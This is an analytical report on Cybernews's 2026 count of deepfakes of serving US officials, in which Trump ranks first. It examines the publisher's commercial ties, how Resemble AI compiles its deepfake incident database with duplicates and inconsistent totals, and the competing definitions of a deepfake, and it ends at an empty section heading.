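# The Cybernews count of deepfakes of US officials, and what it means that Trump comes first

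## What Cybernews counted and what it found

In April 2026 Cybernews, an online publication about computer security, reported that it had counted 156 deepfakes of serving US officials over roughly two years. By its count, 90 were of President Donald Trump, 13 of Secretary of State Marco Rubio and 12 of Vice President JD Vance. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not.

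Cybernews found the deepfakes by searching a list of publicly reported incidents that Resemble AI, a company selling synthetic voices and deepfake detection, keeps on its website. The totals therefore depend on which incidents Resemble included and how Cybernews assigned cases to officials. This report takes the figures and method from press coverage. The outlets agree on the main numbers, but none lists the 156 cases individually.

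### The publisher

Cybernews started in 2019 and belongs to Mediatech, a publishing house in Vilnius, Lithuania. Mediatech is a portfolio company of Tesonet, a Lithuanian firm that founds and backs technology businesses. When Tesonet (2025) announced that Mediatech was buying into the Lithuanian news group 15min, it described Cybernews as Mediatech's best-known project and put the 2024 audience of all its platforms at over 100 million. In a job advertisement, *Artificial Intelligence Reporter (Cybernews)*, Mediatech calls Cybernews "an independent media outlet" with its own journalists, researchers and security experts.

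It is fair to ask whom Cybernews is independent of. According to *Our review and research guidelines*, published by its sister site VPNpro, Mediatech's investors are the founders of Nord Security, the company behind NordVPN and Surfshark. Both products are virtual private networks (VPNs), services that encrypt a customer's internet traffic and hide where it comes from. VPNpro tests and ranks VPNs, including its owners' products, and discloses the link to its readers.

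Much of the money appears to come from affiliate marketing, in which a site earns a commission when a reader follows its link and buys something. In Mediatech's *Junior*, a job advertisement for an affiliate manager, the company calls its affiliate department "our main engine". Cybernews has also sought publicity from early on. LKI Consulting, a public relations consultancy, advertises that it ran five campaigns for Cybernews and won more than 1,900 media placements in six months, though this figure may be inflated because the consultancy is promoting its own work.

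Cybernews benefits when a security statistic is widely shared, and businesses linked to its owners sell products to people who worry about security. This doesn't make its deepfake count wrong. Resemble AI has a similar commercial interest, since it sells tools for detecting the deepfakes it lists.

### How earlier Cybernews figures fared

The response to some of Cybernews's earlier totals is a more specific reason for care. On 18 June 2025 it reported on 30 exposed datasets containing a total of 16 billion login credentials. News outlets around the world repeated the figure, many of them describing the exposure as the largest data breach in history, and security specialists objected almost immediately.

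CyberScoop's *The ‘16 billion password breach’ story is a farce* collected their complaints. Cybernews had offered three screenshots as evidence. Bob Diachenko, the researcher credited with the discovery, conceded to CyberScoop that the total added up records found since the start of the year and did not come from one breach. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training body, said that none of its intelligence sources could confirm anything new in the material. Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future compared the published samples with older leaks and concluded that most, if not all, of the credentials had leaked before. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7, another security company, said the datasets overlapped heavily and called the result a "recycled, inflated dataset to generate fear".

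The most concrete criticism came after Cybernews added the names of the datasets to its article. Dissent (2025), in *No, the 16 billion credentials leak is not a new data breach*, reported an analysis by a leak-hunter who posts as JayeLTee. Two of the datasets, totaling about 743.5 million records, came from the known breach of the company National Public Data and contained no passwords. Another, with about 3.9 billion records, was a version of a compilation of old breaches already exposed in late 2024. By that count, these three datasets alone made more than a quarter of the 16 billion records old material. Dissent, who runs the site DataBreaches.net, announced that it would no longer report leaks "discovered" by Cybernews unless a reliable source confirmed them.

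Cybernews defended the story. Its researchers wrote that "these aren't just old breaches being recycled" and that only one of the 30 datasets had come to light before, as quoted in TechRepublic's *16 Billion Credentials Leaked, Though Some Critics Question the Data*. Cybernews also amended the article, adding a notice that it was updating the story with clarifications "in response to public discourse", which Gizmodo's *What we know so far* quotes. The original article had qualified the 16 billion figure further down, but people repeated the figure without the qualification. According to a passage quoted in heise online's *16 billion credentials*, most of the data was a mixture of output from infostealers (malware that copies saved passwords off an infected computer), lists that attackers use for trying stolen passwords on other sites, and repackaged leaks.

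The 2025 story was one of several similar Cybernews reports. PC Gamer's *No, 16 billion passwords didn't just get exposed in a mega hack* mentions earlier ones of 10 billion passwords and 26 billion records. In June 2026, two months after the deepfake count, Cybernews reported a database of 24 billion, which TechRadar's *The credential data leak is dangerous simply because of its enormous size* describes as a compilation that includes data from earlier breaches.

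The password story is weaker evidence against the tally of 156 deepfakes than it might first seem. One person could read 156 entries in a day or two, whereas nobody can inspect 16 billion passwords by hand, and the entries come from a public list that Cybernews did not write. But the password story added up overlapping sets of records as if every record were new, and a tally based on a list of news stories could count the same incident twice in the same way. Resemble AI's *2025 deepfake threat report* gives 1,567 unique incidents for that year out of about 3,253 reported.

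### The search

The database held over 2,000 cases when Cybernews searched it, the earliest from 11 March 2024, according to Moore's article for the technology site TechRadar, *New report claims Trump is the most-deepfaked US politicans*. A copy from April 2025, Resemble AI's *Deepfake Incident Database*, has columns for the date, a description of the incident, the target, the type of media and the news source. Cybernews searched the database for 602 people. Compare the Cloud's *156 deepfakes of serving US officials recorded in two years* lists the offices they held: President, Vice President, Cabinet member, governor and member of Congress.

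No outlet breaks the 602 down, but the number fits a simple sum:

1 President + 1 Vice President + 15 Cabinet secretaries + 50 governors + 100 senators + 435 representatives = 602

This is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Tampa Free Press' *The Digital Double*, the fullest of the press accounts, gives the number of House members as 435. It also says that one in five Cabinet members appears in the data, which is exactly three people if the Cabinet has 15. There are 15 executive departments, each headed by a secretary or, at the Justice Department, the Attorney General. If that number is right, Cybernews left out officials who hold Cabinet rank without running a department, such as the director of the CIA. It also left out the governors of US territories and the House's nonvoting delegates. It did not search for judges or generals.

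It is unclear from the coverage whether Cybernews searched the target column, the descriptions or both. The choice could affect the count, because a description may mention Trump when the fake shows somebody else.

It is also unclear how Cybernews treated the months before an official took up the present post. The database begins in March 2024, when Trump was a candidate and both Rubio and Vance were senators. Several outlets use the phrase "currently serving", which suggests that Cybernews listed people in office in 2026 and then searched the whole period for their names. If so, the count includes fakes of Trump from the 2024 campaign but excludes fakes of Joe Biden, who was President for the first ten months of the period. Trump would then rank first only among people who held office in the spring of 2026. The reported figures don't show whether Biden or Kamala Harris had more fakes than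 Rubio over the same two years.

### The results

| Official | Office | Party | Instances | Share of 156 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | President | Republican | 90 | 57.7% |
| Marco Rubio | Secretary of State | Republican | 13 | 8.3% |
| JD Vance | Vice President | Republican | 12 | 7.7% |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Representative | Democrat | 9 | 5.8% |
| Amy Klobuchar | Senator | Democrat | 6 | 3.8% |
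| Hakeem Jeffries | House Minority Leader | Democrat | 5 | 3.2% |
| 17 others | various | both | 21 | 13.5% |

The last row is calculated by subtraction. Compare the Cloud reports that only 23 of the 602 officials had a recorded deepfake. Leaving out the six named officials, the other 17 account for the remaining 21 instances. An instance here means one official in one incident. Press accounts use "instance" and "incident" interchangeably, which makes no difference as long as each fake shows a single official. The other 579 people on the list, about 96 percent, had no recorded deepfake.

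The 156 cases involving US officials make up less than 8 percent of the more than 2,000 in the database. The rest concern celebrities, private individuals, politicians abroad, and Americans who were out of office by 2026.

Tampa Free Press reports 119 instances for Republicans, or 76 percent, and 37 for Democrats. Without Trump, Democrats have the larger share, 37 of 66. Trump, Rubio and Vance together make up 115 of the Republican instances, which leaves four for all other Republicans in Congress, the Cabinet and governors' offices. Those four instances can involve at most four people, so at least 13 of the 17 unnamed officials must be Democrats (or independents, if Cybernews grouped them with the Democrats). With the three named Democrats, that makes at least 16 of the 23 officials who had any recorded deepfakes.

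### How the press told it

Most outlets attributed the concentration to fame. Compare the Cloud said the chance of being deepfaked falls in large bodies such as the House and Senate, where individual members are less well known. Tampa Free Press concluded that a politician who is not a household name is unlikely to be faked. They may well be right, but the database relies on public reports, and reporters also pay more attention to well-known people, so the same pattern could arise even if obscure members of Congress were faked fairly often.

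The coverage went beyond the figures on who made the fakes. Moore wrote in TechRadar that "scammers have also targeted" Cabinet members, governors and members of Congress, and took the short list of names as a sign that scammers pick recognisable faces to attract victims. The article closes by advising readers to be wary of sites that ask for payment details. The reported results show how often an official appears, but they aren't broken down by maker or purpose, so they don't show how many of the fakes were used to try to take anyone's money.

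None of the three examples in the coverage is a fraud in the ordinary sense. Moore says Trump's total is no great surprise, because Trump likes to post mocked-up or deepfaked images of himself. Tampa Free Press describes two of these: a picture of Trump with a "TRUMP 2028" sign, and one of Trump as the pope that the White House put out. (It dates the first to November 2026, which was still in the future when the study appeared.) Its one Democratic example is a fake of Ocasio-Cortez, about a clothing advertisement, which the television host Chris Cuomo shared. Three examples cannot show what the other 153 were like, but the coverage's focus on scammers is odd when Trump, who tops the list, publishes some of the fakes himself.

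The scam interpretation still spread. SC Media's *Deepfake incidents targeting US officials rise*, a short item for security professionals that names TechRadar as its only source, repeats that scammers make strategic use of recognisable figures and files the story under phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money). It omits Trump's habit of posting such images, which Moore had mentioned, and reports a "significant rise" in incidents over the two years. Moore had written of "growing use" but gave no year-by-year figures, and neither Compare the Cloud nor Tampa Free Press supplies any. All of them give a single total for the whole period, which can't show whether deepfakes of officials became more or less common.

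## What counts as a deepfake

A recording is a deepfake if someone made or altered it with AI, it reproduces a real person's face or voice, and a viewer could take it as real. The third condition is needed because a recording that no viewer could believe doesn't make the person seem to do or say anything. Most frauds that reach the news meet all three conditions. Parody is harder to classify, and so is media that is about a politician but doesn't imitate one. Resemble AI's database contains both.

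### How the fakes are made

The word "deepfake" dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated sexual material made by swapping faces, according to *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025). A face swap puts one person's face on another person's body. Full Fact's *Zelenskyy belly dancing video is a deepfake* describes one example, in which someone put the Ukrainian president's face on a dancer's body. The survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Software finds, aligns and crops the face in each frame. A model that has learned the wanted face from many pictures, taken from different angles and in different light, then draws that face with the pose and expression of the original. Finally, the new face is blended into the frame to hide the edges and match the colours.

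A lip-sync leaves most of a real video unchanged. The maker generates new speech with a voice clone, an AI imitation of a particular person's voice made from recordings, and a second model redraws the mouth to match. In June 2025, a lip-sync appeared to show Trump banning the production of Teslas. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump announcing US ban on Tesla production is fake* (2025) traced the footage to a real Oval Office appearance a week earlier. The maker had mirrored the footage, which moved Trump's flag pin to the wrong lapel, and the area around the mouth was blurry. Rita Singh, a voice scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, noticed that the speaker never took a breath between vowels.

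Fully generated images and videos need no original footage. Many generators use diffusion. In training, the model learns to remove noise that has been gradually added to pictures, and it can then turn pure noise, step by step, into a scene that a user has described in words. After Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy argued in the Oval Office on 28 February 2025, people circulated AI clips of the two men fighting. *Tense Trump-Zelenskyy exchange inspires AI-generated fight scenes in Oval Office*, an analysis from the European Broadcasting Union, notes that Trump's face stretches in different directions during one clip.

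The line between ordinary editing and a deepfake is less clear. Gazis and colleagues describe a scale that runs from cropping and colour correction, through retouched faces and erased objects, to swaps and clones that attribute invented words to someone. For something to count as a deepfake, they require only that AI "materially" helped make it. A lip-synced video therefore counts, even though most of the picture comes from a real camera.

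Two April 2025 entries in the database are closer to borderline. In one, attackers on a Zoom call with Kenny Li, a co-founder of Manta Network, posed as his colleagues by playing pre-recorded footage, and Resemble AI's description doesn't mention AI. The other concerns the film *The Brutalist*, for which an AI tool corrected the Hungarian pronunciation of Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones. AI changed what audiences heard the actors say, and audiences had no reason to doubt it, but few people would call the result a fake of Brody.

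### Two videos about a jeans advertisement

In the summer of 2025, the clothing company American Eagle ran an advertisement in which the actress Sydney Sweeney played on "good jeans" and "good genes". Critics heard an allusion to eugenics, and Trump praised the advertisement. Within days, AI videos of two Democrats complaining about it appeared.

Tampa Free Press chose a deepfake of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as its Democratic example. In it, she appeared to speak on the floor of Congress, calling Sydney Sweeney an "Aryan goddess" and the campaign "blatant Nazi propaganda", as quoted in TV Insider's *NewsNation’s Chris Cuomo Roasted After Falling for AOC-Sydney Sweeney Deepfake*. Salon's *NewsNation’s Cuomo falls for AOC Sydney Sweeney deepfake* (2025) reports that an Instagram account named MemeRunnerGPT posted it with a watermark that read "parody 100% made with AI". Nobody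 has publicly identified the person behind the account. The AI Incident Database's *Chris Cuomo Amplifies Reportedly Labeled Deepfake Video of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez* lists the creator and the tools as unconfirmed.

On 6 August Chris Cuomo, a NewsNation television host, shared the clip and asked why the jeans advertisement "deserved time on floor of congress" when Ocasio-Cortez had said nothing about Hamas. (Most accounts place the post on X, but the AI Incident Database lists Instagram.) She replied that it was a deepfake and told him to use his critical thinking skills. Cuomo deleted the post and admitted she was right, but added that "it really does sound like you". He also admitted that he hadn't listened to the whole clip. That evening he gave a partial apology on air and pressed her again about Hamas. The Daily Beast's *Chris Cuomo Gives AOC Bizarre Non-Apology After Falling for Sydney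 Sweeney Deepfake* quotes him as saying in the apology that the fake "did seem like something she would say".

The fake video of Senator Amy Klobuchar is an altered version of real footage. On 30 July she and Senator Marsha Blackburn led a hearing on data privacy, and Klobuchar posted her remarks on YouTube. In *Video Of Amy Klobuchar Saying 'Perfect Titties' About The Sydney Sweeney Ad*, a fact check for Lead Stories, Tereszcuk (2025) found that the altered version appeared on YouTube the same day, under a caption that began "BREAKING!!!", and on X a day later. In it, Klobuchar demands that Democrats get advertisements too, though they are "too fat to wear jeans or too ugly to go outside". Tereszcuk names no maker and mentions no parody label.

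Klobuchar noticed the clip later that week, when it had more than a million views on X. She wanted the platforms to remove it or at least label it as altered. TikTok removed it and Meta labelled it. X did neither, although its rules forbid manipulated media that may cause widespread confusion. It suggested that she try to get a Community Note, a correction written by users, but wouldn't help her add one. Klobuchar described this in The New York Times on 20 August, in an article her office reissued as *Klobuchar Op-Ed in The New York Times*. She hoped most people would recognise the video as fake, but wrote that "some clearly thought it was real". She granted that it was far from the gravest threat deepfakes pose, and used the incident to argue for the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would let people demand the removal of AI copies of their face and voice.

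After the article came out, people on X were posting the video more, according to Gizmodo's *Amy Klobuchar Promotes Law Against Deepfakes*, though Gizmodo had trouble finding the post with a million views.

Both videos are AI-made and show a real person, so the doubt is whether anyone could take them as real. The labelled one fooled a professional journalist. Some commentators thought the one with no reported label was too silly to fool anybody. Techdirt (2025), a technology blog, called it "obviously fake and satirical" and insisted that no sensible person believed it. Whether viewers believe a recording depends on the recording itself, but also on how much of it they watch and what they already think of the politician, as when Cuomo watched part of a clip that suited his opinion of Ocasio-Cortez.

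### A disclaimer on another page

A fake of Trump from March 2025 raises the same doubt, though its label is in a different place. In it, he complains that Zelenskyy wore an outfit from Temu, the Chinese discount retailer, to the White House, and says he will call him "Temu Zelenskiy" from now on. The jokes are fairly close to Trump's real manner. A reporter, Glenn, really had asked Zelenskyy why he wasn't wearing a suit, and Trump had remarked on Zelenskyy's clothes.

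*Trump's 'Temu Zelenskiy' taunt is an AI deepfake* (Williams, 2025), a fact check for the Australian agency AAP, used text on the video to trace it to a YouTube account called DangerousAI. The account, which later made the Tesla clip, describes its work as "AI parody", and its "About" page says the maker writes the scripts and generates the voices with AI. By then the video was spreading on Facebook, where that page does not appear. Some users there understood that it was a joke, but others took it as real, including one who was shocked by "such cold blooded remarks" and asked God to shut the president up. Other posts repeated the insult without the video, so their readers had no footage to examine. Dubawa's *AI video falsely portrays Trump criticising Zelensky's clothing* is another fact check of the video.

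This video meets all three conditions. The maker apparently did not intend to deceive anyone, and anyone could learn this by looking up the account, but people did mistake the recording for the real Trump. If the definition required an intention to deceive, the same file would be a parody on YouTube but might become a deepfake when a stranger reposted it on Facebook as news.

### Robots singing about tariffs

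An entry dated 5 April 2025 in Resemble's database lists "Donald Trump and U.S. Tariffs" as the target. It describes how Chinese state media used AI videos with robots and consumers to criticise the tariffs Trump had just announced. Its source is a Reuters story by Slodkowski and Li (2025), *Robots, fraught consumers star in China AI videos mocking tariffs*.

One of the two main videos, from the broadcaster CGTN, is a song in which an artificial female voice laments the price of groceries and cars, over pictures of a woman with an empty fork and humanoid robots dancing in burned-out streets. Its caption was "Track is AI-generated. The debt crisis? 100 percent human-made." The other, from the news agency Xinhua, is a short science fiction film in which a robot called T.A.R.I.F.F. carries out its orders, sees the harm they do and blows itself up along with its creator, Dr. Mallory.

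Neither is a deepfake of Trump in the ordinary sense. CGTN's song plays partly over images of him, according to Time, but Time doesn't describe him as doing or saying anything invented, and a picture of a president in a video about his policy is not an imitation of him. The database has a similar entry three days later, about AI clips of miserable Americans in a garment factory. One of the clips has Trump's portrait in the background.

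These entries are silly, but they matter for Cybernews's total. Trump's name appears in both the target column and the description of each, so a search for it would return them whichever column Cybernews used. Only a person reading the entries could have removed them, and the press accounts don't mention such a check. It is unknown how many of Trump's 90 are like this.

It can also be unclear whether a video is a deepfake when both the person and the words are real. The Republican Senate campaign committee posted a video, labelled as AI-generated, in which Senator Chuck Schumer speaks six words from a written interview he had given. Gizmodo's *A GOP Account Posted a Chuck Schumer Deepfake* calls it a deepfake "by any reasonable definition". That seems right, because Schumer never spoke those words to the camera, and the software invented his tone and expression.

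### A research definition and a statutory one

Researchers use the word "deepfake" in different senses. Liu and colleagues collected 826 papers on deepfakes and used a language model to classify how each understood the term, checking by hand where the model's reasoning conflicted with its answer. Only 659 papers defined the term, even implicitly. Of these, 624 covered deceptive uses and 110 discussed uses that were open about being artificial, so at least 75 covered both. Most researchers evidently have deception in mind, but they might still call a labelled parody a deepfake.

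Gazis and colleagues define a deepfake as media made with material help from AI and plausible enough to "create a credible false impression about who did what, when, or where", regardless of the maker's purpose.

Minnesota, Klobuchar's home state, defines deepfakes in a 2023 election law, *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*. The law covers a recording "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows speech or conduct that never happened. Its production must also depend substantially on technical means and not on a human impressionist. The definition doesn't mention AI, so skilled conventional editing could qualify.

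| Example | Research definition | Minnesota definition |
|---|---|---|
| Klobuchar video | Yes | Probably, unless the vulgarity gives it away |
| Ocasio-Cortez video with its watermark | Arguably, since the speech itself can mislead | Probably not |
| Ocasio-Cortez video with the watermark cropped off | Yes | Possibly |
| "Temu Zelenskiy" video | Yes | Probably |
| Chinese tariff videos | No | No |

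These are interpretations of the wording, not court rulings. The main difference is that a researcher can point to viewers who believed the fake, while a court applying the Minnesota wording would ask whether they were reasonable to believe it. Cuomo's belief is weak evidence of that, because he skipped part of a clip that had "parody" written across it. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024) explains that sharing a fake that meets the definition is a crime only if the person shares it within 90 days of an election, knows or has reason to know that it is a fake made without consent, and intends to hurt a candidate or sway the result.

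The European Union's AI Act has a broader definition in one respect, since it includes AI content that resembles existing "objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic, as quoted by the law firm Freshfields. An AI video of the destruction of the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, another entry in Resemble's database, could therefore be a deepfake in Europe even if it shows no identifiable person. The tariff robots still don't count, because nobody would take them for real. The Act's text also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Since this duty applies only to deepfakes, it would make little sense to say that a label stops a video from being one.

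### Whether to count labelled parody

The practical argument for a broad definition is that labels get lost. Miller (2025) notes in *Parodist Produced Viral FAKE Video* that a parody of Sweeney herself, posted the same week as the Klobuchar video, carried its disclaimer only in the last frame. Trimming the final second removes it. A label can also get lost when people describe the fake without showing it. *Lawmakers ‘Bullseye and Bait’ in AI-Driven Deepfake Campaigns*, a Cipher Brief article about foreign influence, mentions the Ocasio-Cortez video, calls its origin unknown and leaves out the parody watermark.

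The day before Canada's April 2025 election, a TikTok account posted a lip-sync deepfake of Prime Minister Mark Carney announcing that the government would phase out older cars. The video carried TikTok's tag for AI content, a caption naming the voice-cloning tool and the tool's watermark. Still, DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) reported over two million views and comments from people who believed it. Two copies on X in May drew another 2.4 million and 1.5 million views, and X put its "manipulated media" label on only the first. A TikTok commentator then repeated the claim as fact, without the footage, and drew almost four million views.

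On this evidence, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reasonably includes the Ocasio-Cortez video in its AI incidents monitor. The OECD's reason, given in *Chris Cuomo Shares AI-Generated Deepfake of AOC, Spreading Misinformation* (2025), is that people spread the video and believed it.

The argument for a narrow definition is that satire isn't impersonation, because impersonation works only if it fools the audience, and satirists usually want the audience to get the joke. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the same complaint as Techdirt about Klobuchar's call for urgent legislation over what Cato calls a "satirical deepfake". If fooling one viewer is enough to make a joke a deepfake, nearly every joke about a famous politician will eventually count as one, as will pictures like the one of Trump as pope that the White House published.

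A loose definition is also riskier in a statute than in a database. HLLI (2024), a nonprofit law firm, argued in a federal complaint that Minnesota's law could expose a state legislator to prosecution for reposting a parody of a candidate. The NO FAKES Act has exceptions for parody, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that proving parody in court can be very expensive.

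These objections are strong against a criminal law but much weaker against a count, because being included in a count carries no criminal penalty. A count still needs a way to separate jokes from frauds afterwards. The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, introduced in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024), includes satire but records the communication goal of each fake, so users can leave satire out. Resemble's database has no column for this. Some of its descriptions do mention a disclaimer, as with AI videos of Trump's son Barron singing, which many viewers believed despite the makers' notices. A reader could therefore sort at least some of the 156 cases by hand.

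## What counts as one incident

People who agree on which recordings are deepfakes can still reach different totals, because one fake can show several officials and appear in dozens of news stories. For example, one of the AI clips of a fight in the Oval Office appears to show Zelenskyy attacking Trump, and Trump and Vance hitting back. The clip counts as one unique incident, meaning one real event, however many people report it. Resemble AI gave it one entry, a line in the database that cites the Hindustan Times. A second line citing another newspaper would have made two entries but still one incident. The clip also counts as two instances, one for Trump and one for Vance, because both held US office when Cybernews did its count.

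The total of 156 appears to count instances, with each fake counted once for every official it shows. Tampa Free Press reports 119 Republican and 37 Democratic cases, which add up to exactly 156. If each fake were counted only once in the total, any fake showing officials from both parties would make the party figures add up to more than the total. One such fake is a video that the businessman Mark Cuban shared in March 2025, which shows Trump hugging Barack Obama, and Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Nancy Pelosi in MAGA hats. Cybernews may have avoided this problem by assigning each fake to a single official. If it didn't, there were fewer than 156 separate fakes.

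### How Resemble compiles the list

Resemble AI started in 2019 with voice cloning. Its chief executive, Zohaib Ahmed, plausibly argues that building voice-cloning models taught the company how people can misuse them. Resemble's *Q3 2025 Deepfake Report* (2025) ends with a pitch for the company's detection tools, calling Resemble an "essential partner" for banks, government agencies and businesses.

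Resemble AI's press release, *Deepfakes Were an Enterprise Tech Problem; Now They Are Everyone’s Problem* (2026), describes its incident database as "continuously maintained and deduplicated from global media coverage". Resemble sorts each incident by type of attack and type of target. Visitors can also submit cases, but only with a link to a public article. The company promises to check every submission before it appears, according to the current version of its *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database* page. In *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026), a weekly column, Ahmed also follows disputed content and claims still under investigation. Resemble calls its incidents "verified", which seems to mean that a news outlet reported the case and Resemble accepted the report. This is a weaker check than having an analyst examine the recording.

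The web page for Resemble AI's *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026) describes the data as "Deduplicated & peer-reviewed". It doesn't name the reviewers, and it offers the complete methodology to readers who supply an email address. Neither that page nor the press release explains how Resemble decides whether two stories describe the same event. This can't be easy, because the average corporate deepfake stays in the news for three and a half years, according to the press release, so Resemble would have to compare each new story with several years of old ones to catch every repeat.

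### The list in April 2025

A copy of Resemble AI's list from late April 2025 has roughly 290 entries, and nobody seems to have merged any of them. Each is a short summary of an article. Some read as though a language model wrote them. One, about fakes of two Indian actresses, ends with the statement that the specifics "are not detailed in the provided text", which a person who had looked into the case would be unlikely to write.

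The fake audio of JD Vance has two entries. In March 2025 a recording appeared on TikTok of a voice like Vance's criticising Elon Musk, then a prominent adviser to Trump. The opinions contradicted what Vance had said in public. The clip spread to X and drew millions of views across the two platforms, and several online sources shared it without checking whether it was real. Vance and his communications director both denounced it as fake, and AI detection tools also classified it as fake.

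Resemble entered the case on 24 March, citing Newsweek, and again on 28 March, citing NewsGuard's Reality Check, a newsletter about misinformation. Both entries list Vance as the target and audio as the medium, but the Newsweek entry includes the communications director's denial, while the NewsGuard entry includes Vance's own, along with the detection tools and the number of views. Anyone who reads both can tell that they concern the same recording, but a program that looks for identical text would miss the duplicate. Including the Oval Office fight, Vance has three entries in this copy for two incidents.

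The best-known political deepfake of 2024 appears in at least ten entries. That January, about 5,000 New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a man named Paul Carpenter $150 to make the recording. Eight entries cover only this call, and two more cover it along with other cases. An eleventh, from a National Council on Aging round-up of scams, mentions fake audio of Biden and probably refers to the same call.

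The ten entries are dated from April to December 2024, all after the call itself. During those months, reporters covered the investigation, the criminal charges, a $6 million fine for Kramer and a $1 million payment by the phone company that carried the calls. The date column evidently gives the article's date, so a case that goes to court can keep adding "incidents" for as long as journalists write about it.

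Senator Ben Cardin's case has three entries. In September 2024, someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba, who had recently stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister, spoke to Cardin on Zoom. The caller asked politically charged questions, including whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, became suspicious, ended the call and reported it. The entries, from 25, 26 and 30 September, cite Punchbowl News, the Associated Press and Dark Reading. One places the call in early September, while a longer write-up by Resemble on the same web page places it in the middle of the month, so even the event's date is not a reliable way to match entries.

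The Biden and Cardin entries should not have added to the Cybernews count, since both men had left office by 2026, but one Trump case could have. In early 2025 Ukrainian bloggers made a fake in which Trump told Vladimir Putin to make peace or die as various former dictators had. It fooled some Russians, including a lawmaker who accused Trump of scare tactics. Resemble entered it twice, as audio on 3 February and as video on 12 February, citing Voice of America both times.

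Other repeats would have been very easy to find. At least four entries are word-for-word copies of another entry, with the same source. One pair is about a fake recording of Rihanna boasting about her possessions, and another is about a fake video of the South Korean president at a rally.

An entry from 13 February 2025 describes the plot of an episode of *Wagle Ki Duniya*, an Indian television drama, as is clear from its opening words. In the episode, a stalker uses a deepfake of a man named Vivaan to lure a woman named Sakhi into a cab and abduct her. The entry's target column lists "Sakhi". Two other entries describe a BBC journalist who cloned her own voice to test the security of her bank accounts, which was a real event but had no victim.

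The list can also undercount. An entry from 3 January 2025 covers dozens of AI videos of Trump that circulated in Kenya and Nigeria. In one he threatens to withhold aid from Kenya, and in another he demands the release of the Nigerian separatist Nnamdi Kanu. The videos spread different false claims in two countries, and different people may well have made them, so there is a good case for counting them separately. The list gives them a single entry because one journalist covered them in the same article.

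| Case | Entries in the April 2025 copy | Unique incidents | Instances of officials serving in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oval Office fight | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Vance criticising Musk | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Trump's threat to Putin | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Biden robocall | 10 or 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Fake call to Cardin | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Trump videos in Kenya and Nigeria | 1 | Up to dozens | Up to dozens |
| Television plot | 1 | 0 | 0 |

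### Totals that don't fit together

Resemble AI's published totals have the same problem on a larger scale. Its *Q2 Deepfake Detection Report* (2025) gives 487 "verified" incidents for April to June 2025 and 345 for the three months before. It also mentions 226 "major" incidents that were public knowledge in the second quarter. Since Resemble compiles its list from public reports, it is hard to see where the other 261 came from. The report's timeline of major deepfake incidents includes Disney and Universal's copyright lawsuit against the image generator Midjourney and two court filings in which lawyers cited cases that AI had invented, though none of these is a deepfake in any ordinary sense.

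Three months later, the total jumped to 2,031 incidents in Resemble AI's report for the third quarter. The company called these incidents both "verified" and "unique", but in March 2026 it reported only 1,567 unique incidents for the whole of 2025.

| Period | Total | Resemble's description |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 345 | cases |
| April–June 2025 | 487 | verified incidents |
| July–September 2025 | 2,031 | verified, unique incidents |
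| All of 2025 | 1,567 | unique incidents |
| All of 2025 | 3,253 | reported incidents |

One quarter can't contain more unique incidents than the full year. The three quarterly totals add up to 2,863, far above 1,567 but below 3,253. Most likely, the quarterly reports counted news stories, and Resemble merged the stories before it published the annual figure. The press release supports this, since it describes the 3,253 as news stories.

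Some of the details in the third-quarter report must come from a much smaller set of cases. It lists 45 incidents with female targets and 10 with male targets as 34.6 and 7.7 percent of the total, which would make the total 130, not 2,031.

How the stories are spread over the incidents matters more for a ranking of politicians than the overall ratio of about two to one. According to Resemble AI's annual report, 81 percent of the 1,567 unique incidents came from a single outlet, and only 54 came from five or more. If each single-outlet incident had one story, then:

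- about 1,269 incidents account for 1,269 stories;
- the other 298 incidents account for the remaining 1,984 stories;
- 244 of those 298 have between two and four sources, so at one story per source they account for at most 976;
- the 54 most widely covered incidents account for at least 1,008, or about 19 each.

The real numbers will differ somewhat, because an outlet can run more than one story on a case, but most deepfakes on the list have no repeat stories to remove, while a few famous ones may have twenty. Counting every story as a separate incident would therefore inflate the totals most for people whose deepfakes get wide coverage, and presidents are the obvious example.

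The ratio has stayed about the same since. For the first half of 2026, Resemble found 821 separate attacks in 1,760 news reports, according to Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*.

### One incident in thirty days

On 6 December 2026, Resemble AI's *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database* showed one incident for the previous 30 days, down 99 percent from the 30 days before. Weekly figures from September to early November ranged from 16 to 39, with 25 in the last week on the chart, which began on 2 November. Resemble may take several weeks to find and enter a case, so the drop doesn't show that people stopped making deepfakes.

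A delay in adding cases probably doesn't explain the almost empty month. In a copy of the page from 26 September, Resemble AI had already entered 15 incidents for the week then in progress and 32 for the week before. By December those figures had grown to 23 and 34, and the figure for the week beginning 7 September had grown from 17 to 19. So Resemble normally enters most cases within days and adds a few later. That sort of delay might leave the latest week a third short, but it wouldn't leave a whole month almost empty. It seems more likely that Resemble stopped recording in early November, by choice or because something broke, and it may fill in the missing weeks later.

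The gap came too late to affect Cybernews, which did its search in the spring, but it shows how much a monthly figure can depend on one company's work. If a similar gap had occurred in 2024 or 2025, a single total for the two years would hide it.

### The wrong Secretary of State

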